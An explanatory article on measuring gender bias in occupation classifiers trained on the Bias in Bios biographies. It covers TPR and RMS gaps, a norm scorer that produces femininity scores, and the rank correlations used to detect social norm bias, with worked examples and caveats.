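# Measuring whether occupation classifiers favour people who fit gender norms, beyond equal treatment of groups

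## What do occupation classifiers do, and how is their gender bias usually measured?

An occupation classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a text about a person, such as an online biography, and scores how likely that person is to hold each occupation on a fixed list. The occupation with the highest score normally becomes the model's prediction. Work on gender bias in these models has mostly compared groups, by checking whether a model recognises the women in an occupation as often as it recognises the men. A model can pass that test and still score some women above others because their biographies fit the occupation's gender norms better. For example, it might give women surgeons higher scores if their biographies read as more masculine. Cheng and Mackey, with Maria De-Arteaga and Adam Tauman Kalai, named this effect in *Social Norm Bias* (2021) and proposed measuring it with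 rank correlations. They used an existing dataset and compared their results with a standard group measure, both of which are needed to understand the new measurement.

### Uses in recruiting

Some networking sites have a field for a person's occupation, but personal websites often don't. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) describes recruiters who browse candidates' websites and work out their occupations by hand, a task that machine learning could automate. Cheng and Mackey also list targeted job advertising and Google's "People Cards" as uses for occupation classifiers. They cite complaints on Twitter that Google's search results labelled famous women scientists as teachers while labelling their male peers correctly.

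Recruiting software does closely related work on résumés. A single vacancy may draw hundreds of profiles, according to *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026), a report on a research competition in language technology for human resources. Matching systems usually extract job titles, skills and education from each document, convert them to standard terms and then compare the candidate with the vacancy. *STEP* (2026), a study of career-path recommendation, uses a commercial classifier from the company Nobl.ai to map the job titles and descriptions in résumés onto a European list of up to 3,007 occupations. It accepts the top prediction only if the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.45. It puts the remaining entries through a stricter second attempt and labels those that fail again "unknown".

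A missing or wrong job title can matter a good deal later in hiring. Behzad, Devic and colleagues report in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* that the tool, which recruiters use to find candidates, builds its initial list by matching profile features such as job titles, skills and employment history. LinkedIn says more than 5.7 million professionals use its recruiting platform. The audit does not establish that LinkedIn infers titles from free text, so it is evidence that titles matter in hiring, but not that LinkedIn uses biography classifiers.

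### The Bias in Bios dataset

De-Arteaga and colleagues built the dataset that later work keeps using. They searched sixteen crawls, dated 2014 to 2018, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for lines that begin with two capitalised words, presumably a name, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's classification of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged some variants (an economics professor counts as a professor) and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies in English.

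The occupations range from surgeon, nurse and attorney to DJ and yoga teacher. The dataset has 118,400 biographies of professors but only 1,406 of rappers. The median biography is 72 tokens (roughly, words) long. Women make up 46.1% of the people in LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a slightly smaller copy of the dataset, hosted on the sharing site Hugging Face.

The opening sentence of each biography names the person's occupation, so the researchers removed that sentence and had the classifier predict the occupation from the rest. In their invented example, the classifier receives the sentences about Nancy Lee's degree and her experience in patient support and weight loss surgery, and the correct answer is "nurse". They used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25% (99,335 biographies) for testing, with the same mix of occupations in each part.

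People in the dataset did not state their gender, so the researchers inferred it from the pronouns in their biographies, which are usually written in the third person, and sorted everyone into "she" or "he". De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification leaves out anyone who is neither a woman nor a man, and Microsoft's code page for the dataset calls the gender field "binary for simplicity". The omission is hard to fix with this kind of data. When Cheng and Mackey collected biographies with pronouns such as "they", "xe" and "hir", the only occupation with more than 20 of them was professor, with 21.

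Another limit is that people with a biography on the web differ from the workforce at large. An employer or publicist, rather than the person described, may also have written some of the texts. Results on the dataset therefore show how classifiers treat this kind of writing, and are weaker evidence about any particular hiring system.

### The TPR gap, the RMS gap and equality of opportunity

The usual measure starts from the true positive rate, or TPR. For women surgeons, it is the share whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. In general, for gender g and occupation c,

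TPR(g, c) = P(predicted occupation = c | gender = g, true occupation = c)

where the bar means "given that". The TPR gap for an occupation is the women's rate minus the men's:

Gap(c) = TPR(women, c) − TPR(men, c)

A negative gap means that the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men. With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, and a plain average of them would mislead, because a gap of +0.2 in one occupation and −0.2 in another average to zero. Researchers therefore often report the root mean square of the gaps, or RMS gap. They square each gap, average the squares and take the square root:

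RMS gap = √[ (Gap(1)² + Gap(2)² + … + Gap(28)²) / 28 ]

Squaring the gaps removes their signs. It also gives large gaps extra weight, which is the reason *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) gives for using the RMS. If two occupations both have gaps of −0.1, the RMS gap is 0.1. If one gap is −0.2 and the other is zero, the average is still −0.1, but the RMS gap rises to about 0.14.

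An RMS gap of zero has a precise meaning. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, considered yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan, and asked that people who merit a yes get one at the same rate in both groups. Write A for the group, Y = 1 for a person who merits a yes and Ŷ = 1 for a yes from the model. Equality of opportunity then requires

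P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

If Y = 1 means "is a surgeon" and Ŷ = 1 means "the classifier predicts surgeon", the condition is that the TPR gap for surgeons is zero. An RMS gap of zero means the condition holds in all 28 occupations. The condition does not limit false positives, such as labelling women who are not surgeons as surgeons. Hardt and colleagues have a stricter condition, equalized odds, that covers those too.

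They preferred both conditions to demographic parity, which requires a model to give a positive prediction to equal shares of each group. This is because a larger share of the dataset's men than of its women are surgeons, so a classifier that labelled everyone correctly would violate demographic parity but satisfy equality of opportunity.

Papers in 2026 still use these measures, but with variations that make their numbers hard to compare. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) averages the squared gaps but omits the square root, so an RMS gap of 0.11 would appear as 0.012. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) ran 16 small open language models on 30,000 of the biographies and compared the occupations predicted for women with those predicted for men, regardless of their true occupations. Even a perfect classifier would show a gap on that measure. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*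 (2026) keeps to the older practice and reports, for Meta's Llama 3.1 on a reduced version of the dataset, an overall TPR gap of about 6 percentage points and an RMS gap of 28.5. Much of the difference probably arises because gaps in opposite directions offset each other in the overall figure but not in the RMS gap. Chance may also contribute, since an occupation with few test biographies can show a large gap by luck, and squaring prevents chance gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out.

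### The surgeon case

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers on three representations of the text. The simplest, bag-of-words, records only which words occur in a biography. Word embeddings replace each word with a list of numbers that reflects its typical contexts, and the classifier uses the average of those lists. For the third, a recurrent neural network processes the words in order.

With names and pronouns left in, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the men who were surgeons and 54.5% of the women, a TPR gap of −0.165. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. In a group of 1,000 such surgeons, the classifier would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons it found. A recruiter who relied on the classifier to find surgeons would start with a pool that had a smaller share of women than the profession.

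De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that whenever the gender in the minority also has the lower TPR, its share shrinks among the people recognised. This is because the ratio of women to men among those people equals the original ratio multiplied by the women's TPR over the men's. For surgeons, that factor is 0.545/0.71, or about 0.77. They also simulated ten rounds in which each round's candidates were the people recognised in the previous round, and the imbalances grew over time. This is a worst case, since real candidates do not have to pass through the same classifier ten times, but the effect has the same direction for any number of rounds.

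The weights of a similar classifier help explain the surgeon gap. In the single-layer network that Romanov and colleagues trained, "she" and "her" had large negative weights for surgeon and "he" had a positive one, so a pronoun alone lowered a woman's score.

### Gaps follow the share of women

The TPR gap tends to be negative (favouring men) in occupations with few women, as it is for surgeons, and positive (favouring women) in occupations with few men. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured this pattern by correlating the gap with the share of women across the 28 occupations, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation and 0 would mean none. They then repeated the measurement after scrubbing the biographies, which means deleting the person's first name, the pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". In a separate check, they removed first names, swapped the gendered words for their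 opposites and counted how many predictions changed.

| Representation | Correlation, names and pronouns present | Correlation, scrubbed | Predictions that change when gendered words are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

Scrubbing shrinks the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. In the experiments of Romanov and colleagues, the RMS gap fell from 0.173 to 0.111 and the largest gap in any occupation from 0.511 to 0.385, while the average TPR over occupations barely changed. The correlation fell much less. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the gaps, so it would stay the same if every gap halved. The evidence suggests that scrubbing makes the classifier less biased but doesn't change the direction of the bias.

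Results are similar for newer models. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the same task. They found a correlation of 0.76 when they trained it on unscrubbed biographies and 0.70 when they trained it on scrubbed ones.

The gaps survive because the rest of the text still carries information about gender. To test this, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a second set of models to guess from a scrubbed biography whether its subject was a woman or a man. They used the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender and took equal numbers of women and men from each, so that knowing the occupation would not help. Guessing at random would be right half the time. The bag-of-words model was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network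 68.2%. Among the words that counted most were "women", "husband" and "mother". Deleting those would not settle the matter, since so many words correlate with gender to some degree that removing them all is not feasible. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition, behind which the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes. (Scrubbing can also shift the penalty onto particular women, for reasons that belong with the question of why classifiers learn gender norms at all.)

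A TPR gap therefore combines the effect of the gendered words themselves with differences in how women and men describe their work, or in the work they do. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) compares the observed gaps with causal gaps, which isolate the effect of gender from other differences between women's and men's biographies. For nearly all occupations the causal gap was closer to zero, and for a few, such as DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite signs. Recruiting benchmarks also test for the effect of gendered words. The one in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) swaps masculine and feminine job titles, such as "enfermero" and "enfermera", and checks whether the ranking of similar titles stays the same. A system can pass that check and still respond to other features of a text that correlate with gender.

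### Which women does the classifier recognise?

None of these group measures shows which members of a group a classifier gets wrong. Suppose a test set holds 200 women surgeons and the classifier recognises 109 of them, the 54.5% of the earlier example. The 91 it misses might be a random draw, or they might be mostly women who mention their children or their work for a women's medical association. The TPR is 54.5% either way, so the TPR gap and the RMS gap are the same too. Even if the classifier recognised 142 of the women, matching the men's rate of 71% and satisfying equality of opportunity for surgeons, the 58 it still missed could be those whose biographies read as most feminine.

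Hardt and colleagues acknowledged this kind of limit. They call their criteria "oblivious" because the criteria depend only on each person's group, true outcome and prediction. They saw this as an advantage because an outsider can check such criteria without access to the model's workings, but it also means that the criteria treat all women in an occupation as interchangeable.

The TPR also leaves out the classifier's scores. Two women correctly labelled as surgeons count the same, even if one scored 0.95 and the other 0.50. With a cut-off like the one in *STEP*, a slightly lower score can decide whether a person's job gets a standard title on the first attempt. If scores are higher for women who write about themselves the way men in the occupation tend to, no TPR gap will show it. Detecting this requires a second number for each biography, measuring how closely the text follows gender norms.

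## How can a model score how closely a text follows gender norms?

Cheng and Mackey get this second number from a separate model, which they call a norm scorer. It takes a scrubbed biography and predicts whether the original text used "she" or "he". The predicted probability of "she" is the biography's femininity score. A woman surgeon's biography that scores 0.8 resembles the other "she" biographies in the dataset, while one that scores 0.3 looks more like the men's.

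### Gender identity, expression and norms

Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. Gender expression is how they present it to others, for example through clothes, manner or writing. Gender norms are the standards and expectations that women and men generally conform to, including those about personality, behaviour, occupation and appearance.

The femininity score captures the little of a person's gender expression that shows in a short text about them, not their gender identity. A woman whose biography covers only her awards and clinical trials may score 0.2, but this doesn't make her any less a woman. If someone else wrote the biography, the score may reflect that writer's choices rather than hers.

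The score comes closest to measuring norms, but a norm can be either a regularity (women's biographies mention families more often) or an expectation (people think women should put family first). The norm scorer learns only regularities, so whether these match people's expectations needs a separate check. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Recapture Norms* (2019), which trained a similar model on tweets to study the effect of #metoo in Sweden, argues that the two go together, because without gender norms Twitter users would not systematically portray women and men differently and the model would have nothing to learn. This seems too strong, since women and men may also differ in their schools or medical specialties, and a model can learn from those differences whether or not anyone expects them.

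### From biography to femininity score

Cheng and Mackey first scrub the biographies, deleting words such as pronouns and "Dr". Without this step, the score would mostly reflect the pronouns. In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict gender on the same dataset with the pronouns left in. It was right 98.8% of the time and relied mostly on words such as "she" and "her". A model like that would give nearly all women a score close to 1, so its scores would reflect little of how their biographies differ.

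The next step replaces each remaining word with its embedding, or list of numbers, and averages the lists. If a biography has n words with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the average is

x = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

A logistic regression then turns the average into a probability. It learns a list of coefficients W and a constant b from the training biographies, and calculates

femininity score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + W·x)))

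where W·x means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Since x is an average, W·x is the average of W·e over the words in the biography. Each word therefore pushes the score up or down by its own amount. If b is zero and the average push is +0.4, the score is 0.60. If the average push is −0.4, the score is 0.40.

This makes the scorer easy to inspect but crude, because it ignores word order. "Led a team that supported surgeons" and "supported a team that led surgeons" get the same score.

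### Weights that cancel out occupation

Most of the surgeons in the dataset are men and most of the nurses are women. A norm scorer trained on the raw data would learn that "surgery" predicts "he", and the femininity score would partly measure how much a biography sounds like a nurse's. Cheng and Mackey prevent this by giving the biographies different weights in training. If occupation c has S women and H men, the weights are

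each woman: H / max(S, H)

each man: S / max(S, H)

In an occupation with 850 men and 150 women, the larger number is 850, so each woman counts 850/850, or 1, and each man counts 150/850, or about 0.18. The men's weights add up to 150, and so do the women's. In the raw data, a model given only the occupation could predict "he" and be right 85% of the time. After weighting, the same prediction is right for only half of the total weight, so the occupation alone no longer helps predict the pronoun.

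A side effect is that an occupation's total weight is twice the size of its smaller group. The occupation above has a total weight of 300, while one with 500 women and 500 men has a total weight of 1,000. The scorer therefore learns less from very unbalanced occupations, where the concern about gender norms is greatest. The weights also don't make large and small occupations equal, so professors, who account for almost 30% of the biographies, probably have a strong influence on what counts as feminine.

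Weighting doesn't balance specialties within an occupation either. If women surgeons work in paediatrics more often than men, the word "pediatric" will still raise the femininity score. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, instead used matching on 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms. Where they could, they paired each man's résumé with a woman's that had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. Matching removes more of the differences in people's work, but it left them with only 348,000 résumés, and it needs details that many web biographies lack. Even after matching, "pediatric" was one of the adjectives that best predicted a woman's résumé. As a further safeguard, Cheng and Mackey trained versions of the scorer only on words irrelevant to the occupation.

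### Accuracy and the check against rated words

The norm scorer predicts the right pronoun 68% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if the biographies are weighted as in training, and always answering "he" would be right about 54% of the time if each biography counts once. An accuracy of 68% is low for a classifier, but high accuracy isn't the aim, because the measurement depends on finding women whose biographies read as masculine, and each woman who scores below 0.5 counts as an error. However, some errors are just noise, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate them from errors that reflect how a biography reads.

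The scorer probably also misses some of the information about gender in the text. Parasurama and Sedoc compared models on résumés without names, hobbies or explicitly gendered words. They used a measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen woman's résumé gets a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man's. A logistic regression on averaged word embeddings, much like Cheng and Mackey's scorer, reached 0.68. BigBird, a language model that takes context into account, reached 0.82. (AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so the two figures of 0.68 match only by coincidence.)

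To find out whether the scorer had learned anything like real gender norms, Cheng and Mackey used a list of 600 words that Crawford and colleagues published in 2004. Undergraduates at American universities had rated each word from 1 (most feminine) to 5 (most masculine). "Wife", "husband", "princess" and "prince" were among the most strongly gendered, and "pretty" and "handsome" also leaned clearly one way. Cheng and Mackey calculated each word's weight in the norm scorer as the cosine similarity between its embedding e and the coefficients W:

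weight = (e·W) / (|e| |W|)

This is how much the word changes the score, adjusted for the lengths of the two lists. They then compared the words' ranking by weight with their ranking by student rating. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.68, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

Unreliable ratings probably explain little of the gap between 0.68 and 1, because people largely agree on which words are feminine. Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, collected new gender ratings for 5,553 words from people at the University of Glasgow. For the 336 words that also appear in the American list, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.96. Vankrunkelsven, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic gender*, had people rate 24,037 Dutch words and also found high reliability and good agreement with English ratings.

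Part of that agreement may not come from the biographies. Word embeddings already contain associations between words and gender from the general text used to build them, so even a scorer trained on uninformative biographies might do fairly well on "princess" and "handsome". Comparing the correlation with that from the embeddings alone would help show how much training on the biographies adds.

### Words are validated, people are not

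The word check supports the claim that words with a feminine weight tend to be words people consider feminine. It doesn't show that a biography with a high femininity score reads as feminine to a person, or that its subject follows feminine norms in life.

The scores for whole biographies could be more or less accurate than the word check suggests. Averaging many words cancels out some of the noise. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which also scored words using embeddings, concluded that such scores can be noisy for single words but are suitable on average. But words like "princess" rarely appear in surgeons' biographies, and the score may depend more on the degrees, hospitals and journals mentioned there than on the words the students rated. Words with several senses add to the noise. Scott and colleagues noticed that people rate the senses of an ambiguous word differently, while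 an ordinary word embedding gives all the senses one list of numbers.

The score also puts femininity and masculinity at opposite ends of one scale. This seems reasonable for words. *Stereotypically thinking*, a study of Polish and English nouns, found a correlation of −0.85 between the femininity and masculinity scores of stereotypically feminine Polish nouns. A single scale is less convincing for people, because a biography full of both strongly feminine and strongly masculine words can get the same middling score as one with neither.

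A better test would be to have readers rate scrubbed biographies from a single occupation and compare their ratings with the femininity scores, because the bias measure depends on ranking women correctly within an occupation.

### Equally accurate scorers can disagree

Many different models could predict "she" or "he" with about 68% accuracy, and they might not give the same women high scores. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions about the same people. On one dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a model 1% less accurate than the best one made different predictions for over 17% of people.

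They also proved a limit on the disagreement. If the best model has an error rate R, and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the share of people on whom the two disagree is at most

2R + ε

The norm scorer's low accuracy leaves a lot of room for a competing model to disagree with it. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is 11% for a model with 5% errors and a competitor with 6%, but 65% for a norm scorer with 32% errors and a competitor with 33%.

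Two norm scorers that make the same yes-or-no predictions could still give different bias measurements, because the bias measure uses their probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one assigns a person a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), comparably good models may also reach the same decision from different features of the input. For example, one norm scorer might rely on mentions of family and another on adjectives.

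The worst case may be far from typical. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built models from data on over 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons and found that similarly accurate ones agreed much more than the theory guarantees. Their models used a few dozen well-defined features, so models of free text may agree less. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarises earlier work in which disagreement was greatest near the decision boundary and disproportionately affected people from minority groups. Since accuracy is 68%, many biographies probably lie near that boundary.

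Cheng and Mackey accept the objection. They say social norm bias is not a single metric for a given dataset and classifier, because there is no unique norm scorer. They describe their method as a "diagnostic framework" for finding possible harms and report results for two kinds of scorer.

This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to show that an effect exists. The measure pools many women, so two scorers can rank individuals differently and still produce similar correlations. Random differences in the ranking would mostly push the correlation towards zero. But numbers from studies with different scorers aren't directly comparable. A correlation near zero also doesn't show that a classifier ignores gender norms, since the classifier may reward a norm that the scorer doesn't capture. And a femininity score isn't a sound basis for conclusions about one particular woman.

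### Local norms and women's colleges

The norm scorer learns what distinguishes "she" from "he" biographies in one collection of English web pages from 2014 to 2018. Cheng and Mackey present this as a strength because the scorer can pick up patterns specific to the data, but they also note that gender expression keeps changing. The scorer may poorly reflect the norms in another country, on another kind of website or in 2026.

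The patterns also include things that few people would call stereotypes. For example, Cheng and Mackey count attending a women's college as a norm. It is a strong sign that a person is a woman, but this follows from the admission rules and not from any belief about what women are like. When Parasurama and Sedoc applied a BigBird model to résumés, "wellesley" (a women's college) and Greek letters such as "zeta" and "omega" (probably from sorority names) were among the best predictors of a woman, and "eagle" and "scout" were among the best predictors of a man.

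A mention of Wellesley raises a woman's femininity score however she writes. If an occupation classifier then gives her a lower score as a surgeon, that is still a bias that affects almost only women, so the measurement should detect it. But calling it a penalty for feminine behaviour would be misleading, because the femininity score mixes signs of being a woman with signs of writing or living in a way people consider feminine, and a single number can't separate them.

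### Word lists, ratings and embedding directions

A simpler approach is to count gendered words from a fixed list. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes such lists as easy to use and interpret. One list, drawn from film scripts, rates words from −1 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine) and gives "bride" a score of 0.84. Anyone can see why a text got its score, and using the same list across studies avoids the problem of competing scorers. But a list misses gendered words that aren't on it. Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, add that hand-made lists go out of date and often depend on their compilers' value judgements.

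Large collections of crowd ratings solve part of this problem, because they cover thousands of words and average the opinions of many people. They also measure expectations directly, which a norm scorer doesn't. But they describe words in general, and a word such as "volunteered" may have a different association in surgeons' biographies than elsewhere.

A third alternative uses embeddings and needs neither raters nor labelled biographies. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) takes five pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", subtracts the female word's embedding from the male word's in each pair, and averages the differences to get a direction from female to male. A term's gender score is its cosine similarity with that direction. The study scored 103,428 terms. The norm scorer's word weights are calculated the same way, except that their direction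 comes from thousands of biographies instead of five pairs of words.

Krishna and colleagues used the biographies dataset to compare two ways of identifying gendered words, a word list and a trained gender model. For both versions, they measured how strongly an occupation classifier's output responded to each word and gave gendered words more weight. They then asked crowd workers whether the classifier's mistakes on 900 biographies looked biased, and correlated the answers with each version of the measure. Their baseline was a simpler measure that swaps the gendered words and records how much the prediction changes.

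| How the measure identifies gendered words | Correlation with crowd workers' judgements |
|---|---|
| Gender model trained on the biographies | 0.441 |
| Gender model trained on online comments | 0.365 |
| Word list | 0.363 |
| Baseline: swapping gendered words | 0.326 |
| Gender model trained on biographies, with half of the women removed | 0.259 |

The gender model did best when it was trained on the same dataset, which supports learning norms from the data at hand. When it was trained on different texts, its advantage over the word list almost disappeared, and a model trained on too few women did worse than the baseline. The comparison is only indirect evidence about Cheng and Mackey's scorer, because this gender model could use pronouns and the crowd workers judged predictions rather than how feminine the texts were. The workers also agreed only moderately. Krishna and colleagues recommend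 using a word list when a good gender model for the dataset isn't available.

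## How are the two rank correlations calculated, and how far can they be trusted?

Each woman's biography now has a femininity score and the occupation classifier's score for her true occupation. Cheng and Mackey correlate the two among the women in each occupation, which gives 28 within-occupation correlations, r_c. They then correlate those 28 values with the share of women in each occupation, p_c, which gives one cross-occupation correlation, ρ. Both are Spearman correlations, so they depend only on the order of the numbers. Very small differences in scores can therefore produce a strong correlation, which makes the results easy to over-interpret.

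### The within-occupation correlation, r_c

Write Y_c(x) for the classifier's score for occupation c on biography x, G(x) for the femininity score, and S_c for the "she" biographies of people who really have that occupation. Then

r_c = Spearman's correlation between Y_c(x) and G(x), over all x in S_c

To calculate it, replace each score with its rank and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. If no two scores are equal, a shorter formula gives the same answer:

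r_c = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of women and d is the difference between a woman's two ranks. The table shows the calculation for an invented example of six women surgeons, ranked from lowest to highest.

| Surgeon | Femininity score | Rank | Classifier's surgeon score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.95 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.70 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
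| C | 0.45 | 3 | 0.80 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 0.60 | 4 | 0.55 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0.70 | 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 0.90 | 6 | 0.30 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 66, so

r_c = 1 − (6 × 66) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 396/210 = −0.886

r_c is negative when women whose biographies read as more masculine tend to get higher scores, and positive when women whose biographies read as more feminine do. An r_c of zero means that scores have no overall tendency to rise or fall with femininity, but a classifier that gave low scores to both the most masculine and the most feminine biographies could also produce a zero. Cheng and Mackey give the range of r_c as 0 to 1 in their definition, which must be a slip, since a Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1 and they report and interpret negative values.

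Counting pairs makes a correlation easier to interpret. Six surgeons form 15 pairs, and in 13 of them the woman with the less feminine biography has the higher surgeon score. The exceptions are B and C, and D and E. Correlations in large datasets are usually much weaker. As a rough guide, the woman with the less feminine biography scores higher in about 60% of pairs when r_c is −0.30, and in about 53% when it is −0.10. With no association, the figure would be 50%.

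### What ranks keep and what they discard

Cheng and Mackey chose Spearman's correlation because Pearson's measures only how close a relation is to a straight line. A classifier might penalise feminine writing heavily up to some point and hardly at all beyond it, and a rank correlation would still capture the trend.

Using ranks also keeps the result from depending on an arbitrary choice of scale. A classifier's output can be written as a probability or as log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability), which contain the same information. For the six surgeons, the Pearson correlation is −0.92 with probabilities and −0.89 with log-odds. Spearman's is −0.886 either way, because the conversion doesn't change anyone's rank. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) lists this dependence on scale among the known shortcomings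 of Pearson's correlation, along with its sensitivity to outliers.

The drawback is that r_c doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. If the six surgeons had scores between 0.990 and 0.995 in the same order, r_c would still be −0.886, though a recruiter would probably treat all six women alike. Because r_c measures only how consistently scores fall as femininity rises, we need a separate figure for how much they fall. One option is to compare the most and least feminine quarters of the biographies by average score or by the share of women correctly recognised.

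### Why compare only women in the same occupation

If r_c also covered women who aren't surgeons, it would partly measure how well the classifier distinguishes surgeons from people in other occupations. A nurse should get a low surgeon score, so if nurses' biographies also read as more feminine than surgeons', the correlation would be negative even for a classifier that ignored gender norms among surgeons.

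Combining women and men can reverse the sign of the correlation. Suppose three women surgeons have femininity scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and surgeon scores of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. Three men have femininity scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and surgeon scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Within each gender, a more feminine biography always gets a higher surgeon score, so the rank correlation is 1. But for all six people it is −0.54, because the men have lower femininity scores and higher surgeon scores than the women.

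*Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (2024) defines the within-group, between-group and total correlations as separate quantities. The TPR gap already measures the difference between women and men. Restricting r_c to one gender excludes that difference, so r_c measures something the TPR gap can't.

### The cross-occupation correlation, ρ

If H_c is the set of "he" biographies in occupation c, the share of women is

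p_c = |S_c| / (|S_c| + |H_c|)

where the vertical bars mean the number of biographies in the set. The cross-occupation correlation is then

ρ = Spearman's correlation between p_c and r_c, over all occupations c

Each occupation is now a single data point. Here is an invented example with five of them:

| Occupation | Share of women, p_c | Rank | r_c | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1 | −0.30 | 1 | 0 |
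| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | −0.10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3 | −0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 0 |

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

A positive ρ means that r_c tends to be higher in occupations with more women. In this example, the classifier favours masculine biographies in the occupation with the fewest women and feminine ones in the occupation with the most. A negative ρ would mean that r_c tends to fall as the share of women rises, and a ρ of zero would mean that r_c has no overall trend.

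However, very different sets of r_c can produce the same ρ:

| Change to the example | r_c in occupations 1 to 5 | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30, −0.10, −0.15, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Divide every r_c by ten | −0.030, −0.010, −0.015, 0.010, 0.025 | 0.9 |
| Add 0.40 to every r_c | 0.10, 0.30, 0.25, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Make every r_c close to −0.30 | −0.31, −0.28, −0.30, −0.32, −0.29 | 0 |

Dividing every r_c by ten almost removes the effect. In occupation 1, the woman with the less feminine biography now scores higher in about 51% of pairs instead of 60%. But ρ doesn't change, because the occupations stay in the same order. If a study reported only ρ, a fairness method that cut every r_c by 90% would therefore appear to have no effect.

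Cheng and Mackey interpret a positive ρ as showing that the more unbalanced an occupation is, the more the classifier favours the norms of its majority gender. This is true of the original example, where r_c is negative in the occupation with the fewest women and positive in the two with the most. But after 0.40 is added, the classifier favours feminine biographies in every occupation, including the one that is 85% men, and ρ is still 0.9.

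In the last row, the classifier favours masculine biographies in all five occupations, yet ρ is zero. A low ρ is therefore not evidence that a classifier ignores gender norms. ρ measures only whether r_c rises with the share of women, so a report also needs to give the r_c values. Cheng and Mackey plot r_c against p_c for some of their classifiers, which shows the size and sign of each r_c as well as the trend.

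### How precise is a correlation over 28 occupations?

Although the dataset has almost 400,000 biographies, ρ rests on 28 data points. A common way to get an approximate 95% interval is Fisher's transformation, which *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) describes as the most popular approximation. It converts the correlation to a scale on which the error is roughly constant:

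z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

The interval for z is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and its two ends are then converted back to correlations. With 28 occupations, √(n − 3) is 5, so the margin on the z scale is 0.392.

Cheng and Mackey report values of ρ from 0.46 to 0.85. For 0.85, z is 1.256, and its interval of 0.864 to 1.648 converts back to correlations of 0.70 to 0.93. For 0.46, the correlation interval is 0.10 to 0.71. The higher correlation is clearly strong, but the lower one could be anything from very weak to fairly strong.

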